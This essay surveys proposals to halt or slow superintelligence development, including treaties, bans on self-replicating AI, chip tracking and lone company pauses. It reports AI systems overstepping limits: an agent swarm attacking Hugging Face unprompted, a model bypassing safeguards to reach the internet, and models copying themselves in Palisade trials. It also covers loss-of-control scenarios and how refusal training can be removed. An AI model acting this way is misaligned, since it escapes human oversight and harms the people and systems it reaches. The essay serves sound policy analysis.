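In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with the dangers of new technology, published a one-sentence call for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban would last until most scientists agreed that people could build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public strongly supported building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon as a signatory, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement called for a global ban, unlike a 2023 letter, which asked for a temporary pause.

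Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are more certain of disaster than most signatories. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model behaves well. Engineers do not write its aims into it, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will act in an unfamiliar situation. Developers can retrain an ordinary model that misbehaves, but they might not get the chance with one that could outwit them.

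Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team have drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue for it without claiming that extinction is certain. They say that many experts put the chance at around 10 per cent, and that governments already take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

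Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computation anyone may use to train a model, tracks AI chips, and forbids research that would make powerful models cheaper to train. People could keep using existing models and build specialised ones, such as models that drive cars. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems.

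Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under a treaty, people would forgo useful inventions, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. On the risk of abuse, they argue that power would be far more concentrated without a treaty, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that authoritarian states might build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. If China joined the halt, much of his worry about authoritarian states would disappear, but his other two reasons would remain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants him to say whether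 he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of why he thinks Anthropic can build superintelligence safely.

A more serious difficulty is that a treaty has to keep working for decades. If one country cheated undetected for ten years, the first superintelligence might come from a secret project with no outside checks. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders who suspect such a project may have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves. Strict inspection makes this less likely, but Scher and colleagues admit they cannot predict how well it would work.

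### A ban on particular abilities

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at an International Dialogue on AI Safety in Beijing agreed on several "red lines". One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. It gave self-replication as one example of what they might forbid.

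This is Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment applied to AI, and it would burden legitimate users very little. Rival countries might also accept it more readily than a halt, because an AI system that nobody controls is of little use to the country that built it.

But the Beijing wording covers what a system is able to do, and by that standard developers have already crossed the line. Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, copied itself in a third of Palisade's trials, though the targets were easy. The ability is also hard to remove, because it rests on skills that companies want their models to have. Companies can train a model to refuse, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training.

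### A slower pace

In July 2026, 1,337 employees of the leading Western AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Clark reproduces the text in *Import AI 467* and says the signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

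Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, did ask for that in September. His two reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a security test without being told to. He feared, though he offered no calculation, that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet as a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

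He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying them for such faults would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models have these faults, and he believes that even one or two extra years of research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

His November essay proposes a law that would require a company that has trained a much more capable model to wait before using it to improve the next one, to give people time to study the new model. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* gives the waiting period as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a voluntary period of 14 days, with safety research exempt.

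In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a waiting period of 14 days per model generation hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would follow once AI systems were improving themselves. The waiting periods would then total 12 weeks at 14 days per generation, or 12 to 18 months at 60 to 90 days.

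The proposed law would provide roughly the year or two that Amodei says researchers need, but Anthropic's own rule would provide far less. Even the larger figure is a maximum, because a company could continue its research with the previous model while it waited. Häggström also makes a more basic objection, that a slower pace reduces the danger only if people use the time to solve the problem, and nobody knows how long that will take.

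OpenAI published a different proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI system may become, even if it is perfectly aligned. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. Altman and Brockman suggest basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model. But it would be a crude warning of self-replication, because extra training and better tools can make a model a much better agent without making it much better at predicting text.

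### The case against restraint

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises to rules. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and that Republicans in Congress have followed him. In September Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Competition with China is the most common argument for this position. If AI brings military and economic power, a country that holds back will be weaker than one that does not. Opponents of restraint can also argue that delay would harm people, as Max More did in response to Joy. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay would lead to many preventable deaths.

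Other critics worry more about who would control the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. He adds that only large companies can afford the lawyers the rules require, so the rules would protect the companies that helped write them. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that an earlier Amodei proposal would face the same accusation. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

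The worry that rules would favor established companies is reasonable. Anthropic sold shares to the public two weeks before Amodei's second essay, and its shareholders might benefit from rules that only rich companies can follow. But this is a reason to write the rules carefully and exempt small developers, as Amodei's proposal does by covering only companies at or near the frontier.

The argument from competition has a larger gap, because it assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it. If nobody can control it, the first country to build it gains nothing, and its rivals are no worse off for having waited. People therefore disagree about restraint largely because they disagree about how likely loss of control is. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand has good reason to fear China more than loss of control, while someone who puts it at one in ten has good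 reason to seek an agreement with China.

### What companies and governments have done

Companies slowed down several times in 2026, usually for a few weeks. Kahn's August newsletter says OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* says this came after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The same month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* says OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead by 19 November.

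Anthropic's policy once committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it weakened that pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Later that year, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

In November, Anthropic slowed down on its own initiative. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had put off training its next model until January, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. It also suspended general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Mynavi News (2026) adds in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* that the company had moved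 dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Outsiders cannot easily confirm what happens inside a company. In September Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI then made the same promise. Mowshowitz writes that neither has fully kept it, because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

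Governments have mostly avoided binding commitments. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has no legal force. After a summit the same month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The channel would help each country respond to the other's accidents, but it would not limit what either may build.

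In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a much stronger bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and create a government department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also want to pause the development of advanced AI until federal safeguards are in place (Common Dreams, 2026, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027, which makes some legislation more likely, though Trump could veto it.

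Industry opinion has shifted too. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warns that people could lose control of AI that improves itself and asks the industry to stop assuming superintelligence is inevitable.

### What would a ban on self-replicating AI forbid?

The Beijing red line is a good statement of principle, but it leaves open several questions that a court or an inspector would need answered.

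The law would have to define what counts as a copy. In Palisade's trials, Claude installed a Qwen model rather than a copy of itself. If the law covered only exact copies of an agent's weights, an agent could avoid it by installing a different model or by changing a single number in its own weights. A better rule would cover any working agent that another agent installs to continue its task.

The ban would also have to specify whose approval is required. A criminal who releases a replicating agent has approved of the copying, and so has a company whose agent routinely starts extra copies when demand is high. It would be better to require approval from the owner of the computer where the new copy runs. Laws against computer intrusion already require that owner's permission in many countries. They would not cover an agent that rented its own computers with money it had earned, so the ban would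 need a second condition, such as a named person who is responsible for every copy and able to shut it down.

The hardest question is whether to ban the act of self-copying or the ability to do it. A ban on the act resembles the laws against computer viruses, which let people own and study dangerous code but not release it. Such a ban can be enforced only after someone has broken it, when copies may already be spreading. A ban on the ability would apply earlier but would depend on a test. Suppose the test rules out any model that copies itself in more than 5 per cent of trials. The result would depend on whether refusals count as failed attempts, as it did for Qwen3.5-122B in Palisade's trials. It would also depend on how well defended the target machines were and which tools the model had. A regulator would have to fix all these conditions, and developers would then have a reason to train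 models to refuse under exactly those conditions.

One possible compromise is to ban the act everywhere and require tests of the ability before anyone publishes a model's weights. Researchers could then keep studying replication in isolation, as Hintze did.

### What could inspectors check?

Training frontier AI models takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and tracking new ones from the factory. Under their plan, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI processor, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

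Under the proposal, training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Some arithmetic shows how these limits fit together. If one H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them perform 8 × 10¹⁵. They would reach the lower threshold in

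10²² / (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 million seconds,

or about two weeks. They would need a hundred times as long, about four years, to reach the upper one. To finish the same run in three months, a cheat would need about 260 chips, worth roughly $8 million. An inspector would find those harder to spot than a large data centre, because they would fit in one room and use no more power than many commercial buildings. A run of 10²⁶ operations in three months would take about 26,000 chips, which are much harder to hide.

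Better methods would gradually defeat fixed limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² after

ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

The 16 permitted chips could then do in two weeks what now takes them four years. This is why the draft also restricts research. It says that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs use only known methods. It describes restricting research as undesirable but necessary, because otherwise ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. It says that people probably could not monitor ordinary computers and that it would be wrong to try.

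Anthropic is less optimistic about verifying a pause in training runs. It says training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, the equipment has many legitimate uses, and a country that secretly continues while others pause could take the lead. It cites the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that verification can work, but adds that such verification systems took decades to build.

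None of this would catch a replicating agent that uses an existing model. The draft treaty limits training, but a published model needs no more training to spread. The experimental AI worm in Clark's newsletter ran on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, far below the limit of 16 processors. It also used no company's online service, so no company could have cut it off. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model is dangerous merely to run, governments must control its use as well as its training, which requires more invasive measures.

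Companies that rent out computing power can check who their customers are and ask for a responsible person behind each account. Data centres can watch for unexplained transfers of very large files. These checks would make replication harder in the places with the best processors. They would not cover household devices or private computers, where a ban would depend on better security and quick removal, the same measures people already use against ordinary worms.

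Congress is considering a bill that would take the modest step of requiring closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips sold abroad. The Business Times reports that Amodei supports the bill and that lawmakers may add it to a defence bill that must pass before the end of 2026. The tracking requirement is meant to enforce export controls, but an international agreement would need similar records.

### Why published weights cannot be recalled

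A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can refuse certain requests, close accounts or switch the model off if it proves dangerous. Once a developer publishes the weights, each person who downloads them has a copy that runs without the developer's help. Deleting the original file stops new downloads from that address but does not affect existing copies, and the developer may not know who has them.

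A request to delete the copies would have to succeed everywhere. Suppose that 5,000 people have downloaded a model and that each is 99.9 per cent likely to comply, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is

0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 per cent.

On average five people would keep their copies, and any of them could put the file back on the internet. Severe legal penalties would reduce that number, but they would be least effective against the criminals who most wanted to keep a copy.

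Safeguards inside the model have the same weakness. Anyone who has the weights can train away the model's refusals, and the developer's later corrections reach only those who choose to install them. Theft has the same effect as publication, so closed models avoid this problem only as long as their developers can keep the weights secret. That is presumably one reason Anthropic put off its next training run to improve its security.

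For partial relinquishment, a developer's decision can therefore cover every copy of a model only until it publishes the weights. It can keep them private for a year and still publish them later, but it cannot undo publication. This favours testing models first and waiting when the results are unclear. A ban on models able to replicate would now apply mainly to future ones, because the Qwen models in Palisade's trials will remain available whatever governments decide.

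A model with fixed weights tends to become less dangerous as defenders improve, because it does not improve by itself. Most of the common weaknesses it can exploit today may be fixed within five years. But its users can train it further and give it better tools, and many household devices never receive security updates, so old models may still be able to do harm.

Keeping weights private also has drawbacks. Palisade and Hintze could test self-replication because they had models that they could run and alter themselves. If only a few companies had such models, outsiders would have to trust those companies' own accounts of the danger, and fewer people would control a powerful technology. A developer could reduce these drawbacks by giving selected researchers access under secure conditions, but it would then be choosing who could scrutinize its models.

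### Does it help if one developer stops?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Anthropic similarly argues that a pause by one laboratory would change which company leads but would not stop the others.

In some circumstances a lone halt could even increase the risk. Suppose that two developers are racing and that only the first superintelligence matters. The cautious developer wins with probability *p*, and its system causes a catastrophe with probability *c*. For its rival, the chance of a catastrophe is *r*. The total risk is

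*pc* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

If the two are equally likely to win, and *c* is 5 per cent and *r* is 15 per cent, the total risk is 10 per cent. If the cautious developer stops, its rival is certain to win and the risk rises to 15 per cent.

This argument is popular at companies that consider themselves cautious, and they have an obvious interest in believing it. Every developer may think it is the careful one. The calculation also assumes that the rival behaves the same way whether or not anyone is chasing it. If the rival used its new lead to take more care and cut its risk to 10 per cent, the halt would do no harm, and any further reduction would make it worthwhile. Mowshowitz notes that when Anthropic races to set a good example, it also encourages others to race.

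The result is different for dangers that each developer creates separately. Suppose three developers each have a 5 per cent chance in a given year of letting a dangerous replicator escape. The chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. If one developer stops, the chance falls to just under 10 per cent, even if the other two are no more careful. Escaped replicators fit this pattern better than they fit a race with a single winner.

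The main reply to the objection is that a lone halt may persuade others to join. In the racing example, suppose that an agreement would reduce the risk to 2 per cent, and that stopping produces one with probability *a*, while nothing else would. The risk after stopping, in per cent, is then

2*a* + 15(1 − *a*) = 15 − 13*a*.

This is below the original 10 per cent if *a* is greater than 5/13, or about 38 per cent. A developer should therefore stop if it expects its example to work half the time, but not if it expects it to work only a tenth of the time.

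There is some evidence that one company's safety practices can influence others. Amodei says that when job candidates tell rival companies they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, the rivals become more interested in it. OpenAI matched the promise to admit outside evaluators. A pause that costs money is also better evidence of sincerity than an offer to pause if everyone else does. OpenAI's leaders said their September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that they paused without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards.

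So far, however, competitors have copied measures that require little sacrifice more readily than those that require a lot. Freedom Bunker reports four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, soon after OpenAI's pause. Nobody has had much time to respond to Anthropic's delay. President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons is a closer parallel to one developer halting alone, but its lesson is no clearer, because a treaty followed and the Soviet Union secretly broke it.
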